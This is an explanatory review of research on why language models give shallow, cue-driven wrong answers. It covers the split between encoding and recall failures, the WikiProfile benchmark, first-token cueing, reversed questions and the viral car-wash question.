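# Why language models make shallow, cue-driven errors: the evidence on how knowledge is stored and retrieved

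## What a shallow error is, and the explanations on offer

Large language models answer many hard factual questions correctly but get some easy ones wrong. Such an error is shallow when the model can produce the fact it needed, but the question's wording, the order of its parts or a familiar detail in it leads to a different answer. Switching the order of the items in a query can turn a good answer into a badly wrong one, according to *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, a news feature in Communications of the ACM.

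The English rock band Oasis played their first gig in August 1991 at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Suppose a model is asked where Oasis played their first gig and names the Boardwalk, but when asked "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?", it gets the answer wrong. One sentence in an encyclopedia would answer both questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives this example as an illustration, not as the recorded output of any particular model. The paper's point is that an ordinary test score doesn't distinguish this model from one whose training text never mentioned the gig. A grader who marks only the second question records one error for either model.

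A fact counts as *encoded* if the model can reproduce it in at least one favourable context, such as the opening of an article about Oasis, cut off just before the name of the club. An *encoding failure* is an error on a fact that the model does not reproduce in any context tested. The model may still have stored such a fact, because the tests can miss it. A *recall failure* is an error on an encoded fact that the question does not bring out, as in the Oasis pair.

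In a *failure of use*, the model states the needed fact when a user asks for it alone, but does not apply it to the question at hand. For example, a model may advise walking to a car wash because it is close by, although it can state that washing a car there requires bringing the car. The short distance is a *cue*, a feature of the question associated with some answer. "Walk" is the *shortcut answer*, the one the cue favours when the rest of the question makes it wrong. Models can fail in a similar way on questions that chain two facts. Communications of the ACM describes work by Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University on prompts that ask for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The models readily arrived at Stevie Wonder, but gave a wrong answer when that result reached the second step too late. This is a failure of use if the model can name Stevie Wonder's mother when the question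 names him; otherwise, the problem may be recall or storage.

The labels matter because different failures need different remedies. Calderon and colleagues argue that encoding failures call for bigger models or wider training data, while recall failures call for changes after the main round of training or more computation when the model answers. Their scheme, which sorts facts into "knowledge profiles", does not cover failures of use because each of their questions needs only one fact.

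### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of steps:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

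where $q$ is the question and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the tokens of the answer. Early tokens commit the later ones. Once the text of an answer begins with "Happy", "Mondays" (another Manchester band) becomes very likely and Oasis has more or less dropped out of the running.

The program can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called *sampling*. With sampling, the same question may get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence of what a model has stored. Calderon and colleagues therefore collected eight responses to each question.

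The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts. In *pretraining*, an algorithm runs the model on an enormous body of text and changes the weights step by step so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the weights further, using a smaller set of examples or rewards for preferred answers, and turns a program that continues documents into one that answers questions. Neither stage creates a separate table of facts. A model's *parametric knowledge* is whatever it can draw from its trained weights, without search or supplied documents.

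The network is a stack of layers. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and every layer revises these vectors in two steps. First, an *attention* block lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions. For example, at the end of "Oasis played their first gig at the", attention can bring in what the network has computed about "Oasis" and "first gig". A *feed-forward* block then transforms each vector separately and can add information stored in the weights about whatever the vector represents. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into next-token probabilities. Because the number of layers is fixed, a model has a limited number of steps in which to combine facts before it must produce a token.

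*Thinking* loosens that limit. It means any text that a model generates before its answer, whether because the prompt asks for it (chain-of-thought prompting) or because the model was trained to produce it. Each extra token adds another pass through the layers and becomes part of the input for every later token. A model that first writes a few lines about the Manchester clubs of the early 1990s is then, in effect, answering a different question.

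Recalling a fact from the weights is different from looking it up. Many products let a model search the web or a private collection and add the passages it finds to its input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search may return the wrong passage, for example when several entries lie close together in the index, or the model may misread or fail to use the right one. The Oasis error concerns recall from the weights, because search was switched off.

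Pretraining also has a direction, because a model learns to predict later text from earlier text. The sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" gives it practice in predicting the club from the band, but not the band from the club. Researchers therefore distinguish two questions about any linked pair of items. A *direct question* asks for the item that the source text names second, here the Boardwalk. A *reverse question* asks for the item that it names first, here Oasis. The labels depend only on the order of the text, so they would swap for an article that named the club before the band.

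### Ideas borrowed from human memory

Much of this vocabulary comes from psychology. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, analysed the recall of 929 high-school students who had listened to lists of words grouped under category names ("weapons", then "bomb, cannon"). Half of the students saw the category names again when they tried to recall the words, and the other half did not. On a list of 48 words, each from a different category, seeing the names raised recall by 19.8 words, or 126%. Both halves had heard the same list in the same way, so the additional words must have been *available* in the memory of the students who did not see the names, but not *accessible* to them.

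Category names might also lead to lucky guesses, so the two psychologists checked for that. On one 24-word list, students who saw the names wrote down 3.1 more words than students who did not. They estimated that about 0.16 of those would be correct by chance, and the actual gain in correct answers was over ten times as large. Anyone who finds that a hint raises a language model's score needs a similar check.

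Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, defended *encoding specificity*, the principle that a cue works when it matches how the person learned the item, regardless of how strongly the two are otherwise associated. They had students learn words beside weakly related ones, such as BLACK beside "train". In their second experiment, students who got the weak cues back at the test recalled an average of 18.3 words out of 24. When the experimenters switched without warning to much stronger associates, such as "white", the average fell to about 5.5, no better than with no cue. In their first experiment, the strong cues did help a little (13.9 words against 10.7 with no cue), perhaps because some students had ignored the weak cues while studying. The principle is an appealing explanation for the Oasis case, where the question starts from the end of the sentence that the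 model trained on.

People's recall is also inconsistent. Koriat (2000) cites an experiment in which people studied one list and took three recall tests in a row, and only about half of the words were recalled on all three. He adds that someone who cannot produce an acquaintance's name may recall it later or recognise it among several options. The best-known state of this kind is the *tip of the tongue*, in which a person feels sure they know a word but cannot produce it. Calderon and colleagues compare models' recall failures to this state, and compare thinking to the effort of going over related ideas until the word comes. Another borrowed idea is *spreading activation*, the theory that bringing one concept to mind partly activates related concepts, so that "lion" makes "tiger" easier to retrieve. By analogy, related text might help a model retrieve the right answer, but a popular related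 concept might also crowd that answer out.

These analogies are not evidence that models and people share a mechanism. *Empty shelves or lost keys* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a plain-language account of the same research, introduces "encoding", "recall" and "recognition" explicitly "by analogy", and the full paper disclaims any suggestion of human-like processes. The human studies also differ greatly from tests of models. Thomson and Tulving tested whether students remembered that a familiar word had appeared on a list minutes before, which is memory for an event rather than for a fact about the world. The tip-of-the-tongue state is a subjective feeling about retrieval, according to *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* (Cleary and Schwartz, 2025), and a test that scores a model's answers does not detect feelings. Psychology does supply experimental designs, most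 importantly the practice of holding the learning constant and varying only the cue.

### The rival explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation for a wrong answer is that the model's weights never stored the fact. If so, the model should fail whether the question is direct or reversed, and even when it is given the original text leading up to the answer. It should do little better than chance on multiple-choice questions, and thinking should help only where the model can work the answer out from other facts. Calderon and colleagues describe how such an inference could work. A model with no record of Oasis's first gig could still name the right venue if it had stored that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Missing storage is a poor explanation for the Oasis pair, since the model answers the direct question, unless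 it inferred that answer in the same way.

If instead the weights hold the fact but the question fails to trigger its retrieval, performance should improve as the prompt becomes more like the text the model learned from, and thinking should help most with facts that other tests have already shown to be encoded. More storage would do little to reduce these errors.

A related explanation is that the fault lies in the form in which the fact is stored. Perhaps the weights let the model get from Oasis to the Boardwalk but not from the Boardwalk to Oasis, or let it recall the link only when the question is worded a certain way. The model should then succeed in the learned form and fail in others. More training on the same sentence should not fix its failure on the reverse question, but training on text in the opposite order should.

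It is hard to tell a weak path from a missing one. Calderon and colleagues reason that a model with no link back from the club to the band ought to fail the reverse question in multiple-choice form too. But the options put the name "Oasis" in the prompt, so a model could follow the forward link, from band to club, and check whether it fits. Tulving and Pearlstone had a related worry about testing people, because a recognition test gives the person the item that a recall test requires them to produce, so comparing the two is only partly relevant to whether memory holds enough to reproduce it. Success at multiple choice is good evidence that the model holds some link between the two names, but weaker evidence about the direction of that link.

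Another possible explanation is competition, in which the model may be able to retrieve the right answer but gives one with a stronger association instead. Happy Mondays often appeared at the Boardwalk before they became widely known, so a model might have seen a lot of text that mentions both. If this account is right, the wrong answers should be ones that often occur with some cue in the question, and weakening the cue, or changing the detail that makes its usual answer wrong, should shift the model's accuracy predictably. If the model simply lacked the fact, there would be no reason to expect the right answer to return when the cue is removed. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, in Communications of the ACM, describes a compatible picture, in which models have rough representations of how the world works alongside shallower statistical heuristics.

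Some errors may owe more to incentives. A model will tend to guess if its training or grading rewards lucky guesses and gives nothing for "I don't know." That would explain why it gives a wrong name instead of saying it doesn't know, and it predicts fewer errors once abstaining earns credit. This explanation doesn't cover why the model lacked the right name, so it can be true alongside any of the accounts above.

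Sometimes the question is at fault because it is ambiguous. In the Boardwalk example, Northside, another Manchester band, are also said to have made their debut at the club, so the question has a single answer only if "famous" rules them out. Sheffield had a Boardwalk too, and the Clash played their first gig in that building when it was still the Black Swan. A model that answers "the Clash" may have recalled a true fact about a different club. If ambiguity causes an error, the wrong answers should be defensible, and a short clarification, such as "in Manchester", should remove them.

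Reverse questions are especially likely to have several correct answers. Each band has only one first gig, but many bands may have played theirs at the same venue. Calderon and colleagues give the example "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?", which has many correct answers unless the question also names the director, Paola Cortellesi. They had a model with web search answer every draft question, and removed any fact whose question drew several answers or a request for clarification. This filter removed 10.6% of the direct questions. For reverse questions, an earlier check discarded 31.5% of the facts because the direct and reverse questions did not form a valid pair or were too trivial, and the filter then removed a further 13.1%.

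## Tests of whether a missed fact is stored in the model

The Oasis example rests on the assumption that the model had stored the sentence about the Boardwalk, which is hard to check in practice. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights or training text of most commercial models, so researchers usually test for storage through behaviour, by looking for a prompt that brings out the right answer. But a prompt helpful enough to bring out a stored fact may also help a model guess a fact it never stored. Every behavioural test of storage has to address this problem, which Tulving and Pearlstone also faced when category names raised their students' recall.

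### Ten questions about one fact

WikiProfile, the benchmark Calderon and colleagues built to measure knowledge profiles, contains 2,150 facts and ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the group Friends Again. Two of its ten questions test whether a model has encoded the fact. In *proposition completion*, the model continues the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, which is cut off after "along with bassist". The *contextual question* gives the same opening, then asks for the bassist's name. The researchers added this version because a chat model may continue the article sensibly without mentioning Paterson.

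Four more questions leave the article out. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, one in words close to the article's and one in casual wording ("the three guys from Friends Again"). Two reverse questions ask for the band, again in both styles. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of these, with four options each.

The researchers used a series of prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, looking for details that a reader could not easily guess, and to write and filter the questions. They then checked 237 facts themselves, for which four strong models had all failed the same question, and removed 43 as poor. They found three errors in a further sample of 50 facts that three of the four models had failed, so a few flawed questions probably remain.

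The study covered 13 models: four from Google's Gemini series, five from OpenAI's GPT series, and four sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open model, with 1 billion to 27 billion weights. Each model answered each question eight times without thinking and eight times with it, which produced about 4.5 million responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them. A grader based on GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 responses.

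The grade for a question $q$ is the share of right answers among those that the grader could mark as right or wrong:

$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q},$$

where $c_q$ counts the correct responses and $i_q$ the incorrect ones. A model passes a question if $g(q)>0.5$. It *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and it *knows* the fact if it passes all four of the open direct and reverse questions. The encoding tasks always run without thinking, because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts.

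WikiProfile uses these verdicts to sort facts into five profiles. In *direct recall*, the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking. In *recall with thinking*, it encodes the fact but knows it only when it thinks first. In *recall failure*, it encodes the fact but does not know it even with thinking. In *encoding failure*, it neither encodes nor knows the fact. In *inference without encoding*, which applies to few facts, it fails the encoding tasks but knows the fact when it thinks.

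### What the models stored and recalled

The table gives the results Calderon and colleagues report for eight of the models, as percentages of all facts. The last column is calculated from the others by division.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding | Encoded facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 | 74 |
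| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 | 0.9 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 6 |

The paper's frontier models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95–98% of the facts. They encoded but did not directly recall 26–34% of the facts, and could not recall 11–12% even with thinking. By this count, strong models have stored most of the facts they miss.

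As Gemma 3 models increased in size from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to a peak of 33%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling in this family increases what a model stores without necessarily improving what it can access. But a fact has to be encoded before it can become a recall failure, so a model that stores very few facts cannot have many recall failures. As a share of encoded facts, direct recall rose at every step, from 6% to 47%, so the larger models both stored more and had better access to what they stored.

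Rare facts were harder to recall. The researchers compared facts from the least-visited fifth of pages with facts from the most-visited fifth, using page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training text. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Measured by the number of errors, recall is clearly the bigger problem. But the 5-point gap may understate how much rarity affects storage, because a rate close to 100% leaves little room for a gap. Encoding misses were eleven times as common among the rare facts (5.5% against 0.5%), while recall misses were 2.4 times as common (36.7% against 15.4%).

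Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. In multiple choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. The encoding tasks have the same answers as the direct questions, so restricting the comparison to encoded facts might favour direct questions. However, the researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison on all facts, and separately for each type of answer.

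The researchers ran 104 statistical tests comparing the formal and casual versions of the questions, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. Neither style was reliably harder overall, but individual facts could still have passed in one style and failed in the other. If 5% of facts passed only in the formal wording and another 5% only in the casual wording, the totals would match, but those 10% of facts would fail the requirement to pass in both.

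In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they did not encode. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Gemma 3 27B, which was only prompted to reason step by step, recovered about a fifth of the facts it encoded but could not recall directly.

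Some of this recovery may be due to chance. A fact that passes on half of all runs will sometimes fail without thinking and pass with it, even if thinking does nothing. The researchers acknowledge that a model also knows some facts only when it doesn't think. Repeating the test without thinking and counting how many facts "recover" would show how much of the gain is due to chance. Chance probably doesn't explain all of it, because the models' overall scores also rose. Finding out why thinking helps would take separate experiments on the thinking itself.

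### How much of the gap the scoring rule creates

A fact counts as encoded if either of two tasks succeeds, but as known only if all four questions do. That difference would produce a gap even if a model found every question equally hard. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a model passes each question with probability $p$, and that its results on different questions are independent. Then

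$$P(\text{encoded})=1-(1-p)^2,\qquad P(\text{known})=p^4.$$

With $p=0.95$, the model counts as encoding 99.8% of facts and knowing 81%. With $p=0.90$, it counts as encoding 99% and knowing 66%, a gap of 33 points. GPT-5's measured gap was about 34 points. So a gap about that large could appear in a model that recalls facts just as well from a bare question as from the opening of an article.

A model that passes one question about Love and Money is more likely to pass the next, so real results are not independent. If it always passed or failed all of them together, the rule would create no gap. Success rates for single questions would help show where models fall between independence and complete dependence, but Calderon and colleagues do not give them in the main text or the appendices. The closest available figures are GPT-5's rates for pairs of questions.

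Of the facts GPT-5 encoded, it passed the direct pair for 82.9%, the reverse pair for 74%, and all four questions for about 65%. The last figure would be 61% if success on the two pairs were independent, and 74% if every fact that passed the reverse pair also passed the direct pair. The actual figure is closer to 61%, so requiring success in both directions puts GPT-5's score about 9 points below its score on the reverse pair alone.

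The same figures allow a rough estimate of how GPT-5 would do on single questions. If the two wordings are equally hard, and passing one never makes a model less likely to pass the other, then GPT-5 answers one direct question about an encoded fact correctly 83–91% of the time, and one reverse question 74–86% of the time. On average, it would miss 11–22% of encoded facts when asked a single question, compared with 35% under the four-question rule. On these assumptions, the rule accounts for between two-fifths and two-thirds of GPT-5's shortfall, and the rest is still a substantial recall problem.

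The paper's breakdown of errors is consistent with this. Of the facts that the larger models were counted as not knowing, they missed 40–50% only on the reverse questions, 15–30% in both directions, and the rest only on the direct questions. So for most of these facts, the models answered both questions in one direction correctly. The Oasis example would fall into this group, and few people would say that model does not know where Oasis first played.

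Calderon and colleagues chose the asymmetry deliberately. They argue that one success is enough to show that a fact is stored, whereas robust knowledge should not depend on wording or direction. Each definition is reasonable for its own purpose, but the difference between the two rates measures inconsistency as well as recall. Mistakes in the benchmark also tend to increase this difference, because one faulty question or wrong grade can make a known fact count as unknown, while a model has two chances to show that it encodes a fact.

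Changing the pass mark does not remove the difficulty. Encoding stayed near its ceiling in the strongest models even when the researchers required a grade above 0.99, and recall failures made up a larger share of the errors. But a stricter mark lowers the pass rate more on a test with four compulsory questions than on a test with two chances. The existing data allow a fairer comparison, with one question on each side. The contextual question is essentially the direct question with the article's opening in front of it, so the difference between their success rates would show how much the context helps.

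Even then, a model might use the context to infer a fact it hasn't stored. The opening of the Love and Money article gives the year, the city and the names of three other members, and a strong model might infer the missing name from such details. This is less likely because the facts were chosen to be hard to guess and the models were not allowed to think. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the openings do not reveal the answers to every model, but stronger models are also better at using hints. A useful check would be to test them with similar openings about events that happened after their training ended, since any success there must come from inference. The paper reports no such check, so the 95–98% figure is best read as the share of facts that a model can produce when given about a hundred words of context.

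The facts are also relatively prominent, all taken from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Calderon and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other material. Models could have far more encoding failures on a company's internal records or an obscure court case.

### What recognising the answer shows about direction

Calderon and colleagues take the multiple-choice results as evidence that models store links in both directions, but the results don't establish this. When a reverse question lists "Oasis" as an option, a model can check it using the forward link from band to club. The same link is enough to answer the direct question. A model that stored every fact in only the forward direction could therefore do equally well on both kinds of question, which is roughly what the researchers found.

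A model can also use the wrong options to narrow down the answer. The reverse question about Love and Money asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with "three former members of Friends Again", and one of the four options is Friends Again. A reader who has never heard of any of these bands can rule out that option.

Success at multiple choice still suggests that many failures on reverse questions are not caused by missing facts. Training experiments can test whether the link between two names works in both directions, because researchers control the order of the names in every sentence the model sees. They don't have that control with Wikipedia, where the same fact may appear in one order in an article about a band and in the opposite order in an article about a club.

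### Supplying the first token of the answer

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models a much smaller hint. Their method, First-Token Cueing, starts the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and lets the model continue by greedy decoding. The idea comes from research on the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which hearing the first sound of a word often helps a person produce the rest.

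They tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 series, with 270 million to 72 billion weights, on three sets of English questions. The main results exclude questions with one-token answers, because the cue gives away the whole answer. The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors, and at least 40% in all but the three weakest models. For example, Llama 3.1 70B got 3,058 of 12,253 questions wrong without the cue. The cue corrected 47% of those errors but also made 4% of the model's right answers wrong.

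Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected a similar share of their errors. The cue also raised every model's accuracy in all seven languages tested.

Many answers seem to go wrong at the first token. Llama 3.1 8B was most uncertain there, and its uncertainty at that token predicted whether the answer would be right almost as well as its average uncertainty over the whole answer. When researchers gave the model progressively longer openings of the correct answer, the first token alone fixed more errors than all the longer openings combined.

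Some errors remained even when the model was given the complete answer, and these have little to do with memory. For Llama 3.1 70B, they made up 19% of the total. A model sometimes adds words that change the meaning, as when Llama 3.1 8B turned "Colorado" into "Colorado River". The automatic grader also makes mistakes. In a check of 200 responses, its verdict differed from the researchers' on 14, and 13 of those were correct answers it had marked wrong.

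Giving the first token as a cue can help a model guess the answer, as Sok and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. The data suggest that this information does matter, because longer first tokens produced larger gains and the cue was among the least helpful in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter.

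Several of the controls do not rule out the possibility that the right cue works only by narrowing the options. A random first token lowered accuracy by about 23 points on average, and the most probable wrong token from the model's own candidates lowered it by 7 to 15 points in the two Llama models tested. These results show that the cue has to be the right one, but a wrong cue would lower accuracy in that case too, because it gives the model false information.

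The crossed-cue control is more informative. The researchers took questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's leading candidates. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a place, and chose pairs for which the model gave the right and wrong first tokens similar probabilities. They then ran each question twice, once with its own first token and once with its partner's. If "P" and "L" are only hints about spelling, a model asked about the 1900 Olympics should continue with equal confidence from either one.

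All four models in this test were more confident after the correct start than after a wrong one on 60–67% of questions, where chance would give 50%. Every token served as the correct start for one question and the wrong start for another, so the result cannot come from some tokens being easier to continue.

The models therefore contained some relevant information that their own answers did not show, but the effect is modest. If we crudely assume that, on each question, a model either recognises the right start every time or picks at random, a preference of 60–67% means that it recognised the start on only 20–33% of these questions. The preference may also come from information less specific than the fact itself. A model that has linked the question only to a German physicist might continue more smoothly from "Hein" than from "Jean", although both begin the name of a person. Matching the probabilities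 of the first tokens only reduces this problem, because the rest of the name can still fit the topic better. For Llama 3.1 8B, the preference remained when the researchers used narrower answer types.

Llama 3.1 8B could complete some correct answers when given a good start, but it could not reliably find that start itself. Researchers had the model begin its answer with each of 36 letters and digits in turn, then used its own probabilities to choose one of the 36 answers. At least one answer was correct for 64% of questions, but this method raised accuracy only from 50% to 52%. When the model's original first letter was wrong, it usually remained more confident in that start than in the right one.

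Sok and colleagues also compared the cue with sampled reasoning, as a separate sign that the model had stored the answer. Llama 3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times, and the researchers counted a success if at least one answer was right (pass@16). The model succeeded on 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. The overlap suggests that both methods reach many of the same answers. Success on pass@16 is weaker evidence of storage, because a model that guesses correctly one time in ten would get at least one right answer in 16 tries 81% of the time.

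The paper credits this test of storage to WikiProfile, but WikiProfile defines encoding differently. It measures encoding without thinking. If a model fails the encoding tasks and produces the fact only with thinking, WikiProfile classifies the fact under inference. "Encoded" can therefore mean different things in papers that appear to support each other.

### Right answers among the tokens a model did not choose

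Another approach looks at the alternatives that a model considered and rejected. Asked for the capital of Washington State, a model may answer "Seattle" while also giving "Olympia" a high probability. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, treat this as a sign that the model has stored the right answer. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the model's $k$ most probable tokens:

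$$\text{Hits@}k=\frac{N^{k}_{\text{correct}}}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, and $N^{k}_{\text{correct}}$ is the number with a match in the top $k$. Tao and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, but the nine models they tested date from 2023 and 2024.

For Llama 3 8B, the paper reports a rise from 17.2% at $k=1$ to 57.9% at $k=5$ on questions drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Its appendix gives lower figures for $k=5$, between 37% and 48% depending on the subject's popularity. At $k=100$, the figures reach 87–91%.

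Tao and colleagues count a token as a match if it shares three consecutive letters with the correct answer, because many answers are longer than one token. "Symphony" would match "Olympia", since both contain "ymp". With a hundred tokens in each list, some matches will occur by chance. Comparing each list with the answer to a different question would show how many, but Tao and colleagues report no such comparison.

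The measure seems to pick up more than stored facts. At $k=100$, Llama 3 8B scored 68% on popular books and Llama 3 70B scored 44%, although the larger model is generally more accurate on the paper's other tests. Tao and colleagues conclude that a larger model does not necessarily store more facts. The gap could also arise because the two models fill the lower places on their lists with different kinds of tokens.

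Even an exact match can mislead, because "Olympia" might rank highly just for being a city in Washington. A model that hadn't stored which city is the capital might rank Tacoma and Spokane highly for the same reason. A high rank shows that the question makes the right word a likely answer. To show that the model has stored the particular fact, the right word would have to do better than wrong words that fit the question equally well. The crossed-cue control is meant to test whether it does.

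The correct token's rank still helps predict whether the model can complete the answer once cued. Sok and colleagues found that the first-token cue fixed 66% of errors when the correct token had ranked second to fifth, and 30% when it had ranked below the top thousand. Because the cue still fixed some of the errors in the lowest group, a low rank does not prove that the answer is missing.

Tao and colleagues tried to recover some of these answers without being told which token was right. Their prompt allowed the model to reply "unsure", and Llama 3 8B gave an uninformative reply to more than half of the DBpedia questions. The researchers removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens from the list, took the most probable remaining token, and let the model continue from there. Accuracy on DBpedia rose by 0.2 to 11.8 points, depending on the model and the popularity of the subject. For Llama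 3 8B on popular subjects, it rose from 9.8% to 13.6%, far below the 48% that Hits@5 would suggest. The paper does not report how many "unsure" replies became wrong answers.

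## Paired questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer

WikiProfile's facts are obscure enough that a model might never have stored some of them. A model is far more likely to have stored the fact behind the car-wash example, that the car has to be there. Yet in February 2026 a question that depends on this fact spread across social media because chatbots kept getting it wrong: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original post showed answers from four chat assistants, all of which recommended walking. One reply to a similar question, reproduced in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, included a warning that starting and parking the car would take longer than walking.

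Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one interface, soon ran a larger test, reported in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026). Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason, with no other instructions. On the first try, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Opper then asked each model ten more times. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were right every time, 33 models were wrong every time, and the other 15 gave mixed answers.

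The average hardly changed on repetition, although Wunderlich writes that the results got worse. "Drive" made up 21% of the first answers and 20% of the repeats (106 of 530). The repeats mainly showed which models had been lucky the first time. Perplexity's Sonar, for example, was right on the first try and then wrong ten times in a row. Even a perfect score could involve some luck, since a model that answers correctly 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting ten right answers in a row. The scores also didn't follow general ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older, lightweight model, was always right, while GPT-5.2 was always wrong.

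Opper also had Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, put the same two-way choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". That beats 46 of the 53 models by the scores in the article, although the article gives the number as 48. Careless answering may explain some of the people's wrong answers, because someone who taps a button without reading has an even chance of being wrong. It would explain all of them only if 57% of the respondents were guessing.

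Researchers have since tested later models, mostly on related questions. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about a car wash 100 metres away, always with added instructions. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, among others, on everyday choices with a similar catch. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate instead of noticing the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it identified the problem and refused to plan around it in only 54.8% of cases. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept questions that a strong model had already failed, so their results don't measure how often models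 fail in everyday use.

### How the distance and the errand combine

An answer of "walk" does not show how close the model came to "drive". Li and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities inside seven open models. They placed the word "Final:" straight after the question and compared the probabilities of two continuations, WALK and DRIVE. Their score is the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

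$$s=\ln\frac{p(\text{WALK})}{p(\text{DRIVE})}.$$

A score of zero means both words are equally likely. Qwen3.5-27B averaged +2.2 on the car-wash question, which makes "walk" about nine times as likely as "drive" ($e^{2.2}\approx 9$), or 90% to 10% counting only those two words. The models generated no text, so the scores reflect answers given without any written reasoning.

Six of the seven models favoured "walk" in all six wordings of the question, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured "drive" in all six, with an average of −2.4. It chose "drive" in only one of ten runs in Opper's test, so the format of this test may partly explain its success.

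The researchers then varied the distance in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, in both the car-wash question and a comparison question about going out for coffee. Distance is a good guide to whether someone should walk to a coffee shop, but it should not affect the choice for the car wash, because the car has to go there at any distance. If this requirement, or *constraint*, determined the answer, the car-wash score would stay on the "drive" side of zero and would not change with distance.

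Instead, in all seven models, the car-wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee score, but from a lower starting point:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta.$$

Here $d$ is the distance and $\delta$ is the shift when the errand changes. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the average shift from −2.0 to −10.1. At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-8B scored +13.8 for coffee and +5.0 for a car wash. It first favoured driving at 1 kilometre for coffee and at 200 metres for the car wash. At 100 metres, it still recommended going to the car wash without the car.

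A curve that is lower but still slopes suggests that the model weighs the constraint against other cues. The constraint pushes the answer towards "drive", but a strong enough cue for walking can outweigh it. On this account, GPT-OSS-120B gets the question right because its preference for walking is weak to begin with. It scored only +0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so a modest shift was enough to reach "drive". Weighing can also give the right answer reliably. When the researchers varied how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase, the constraint shifted the score so much that four of six models were right at every distance.

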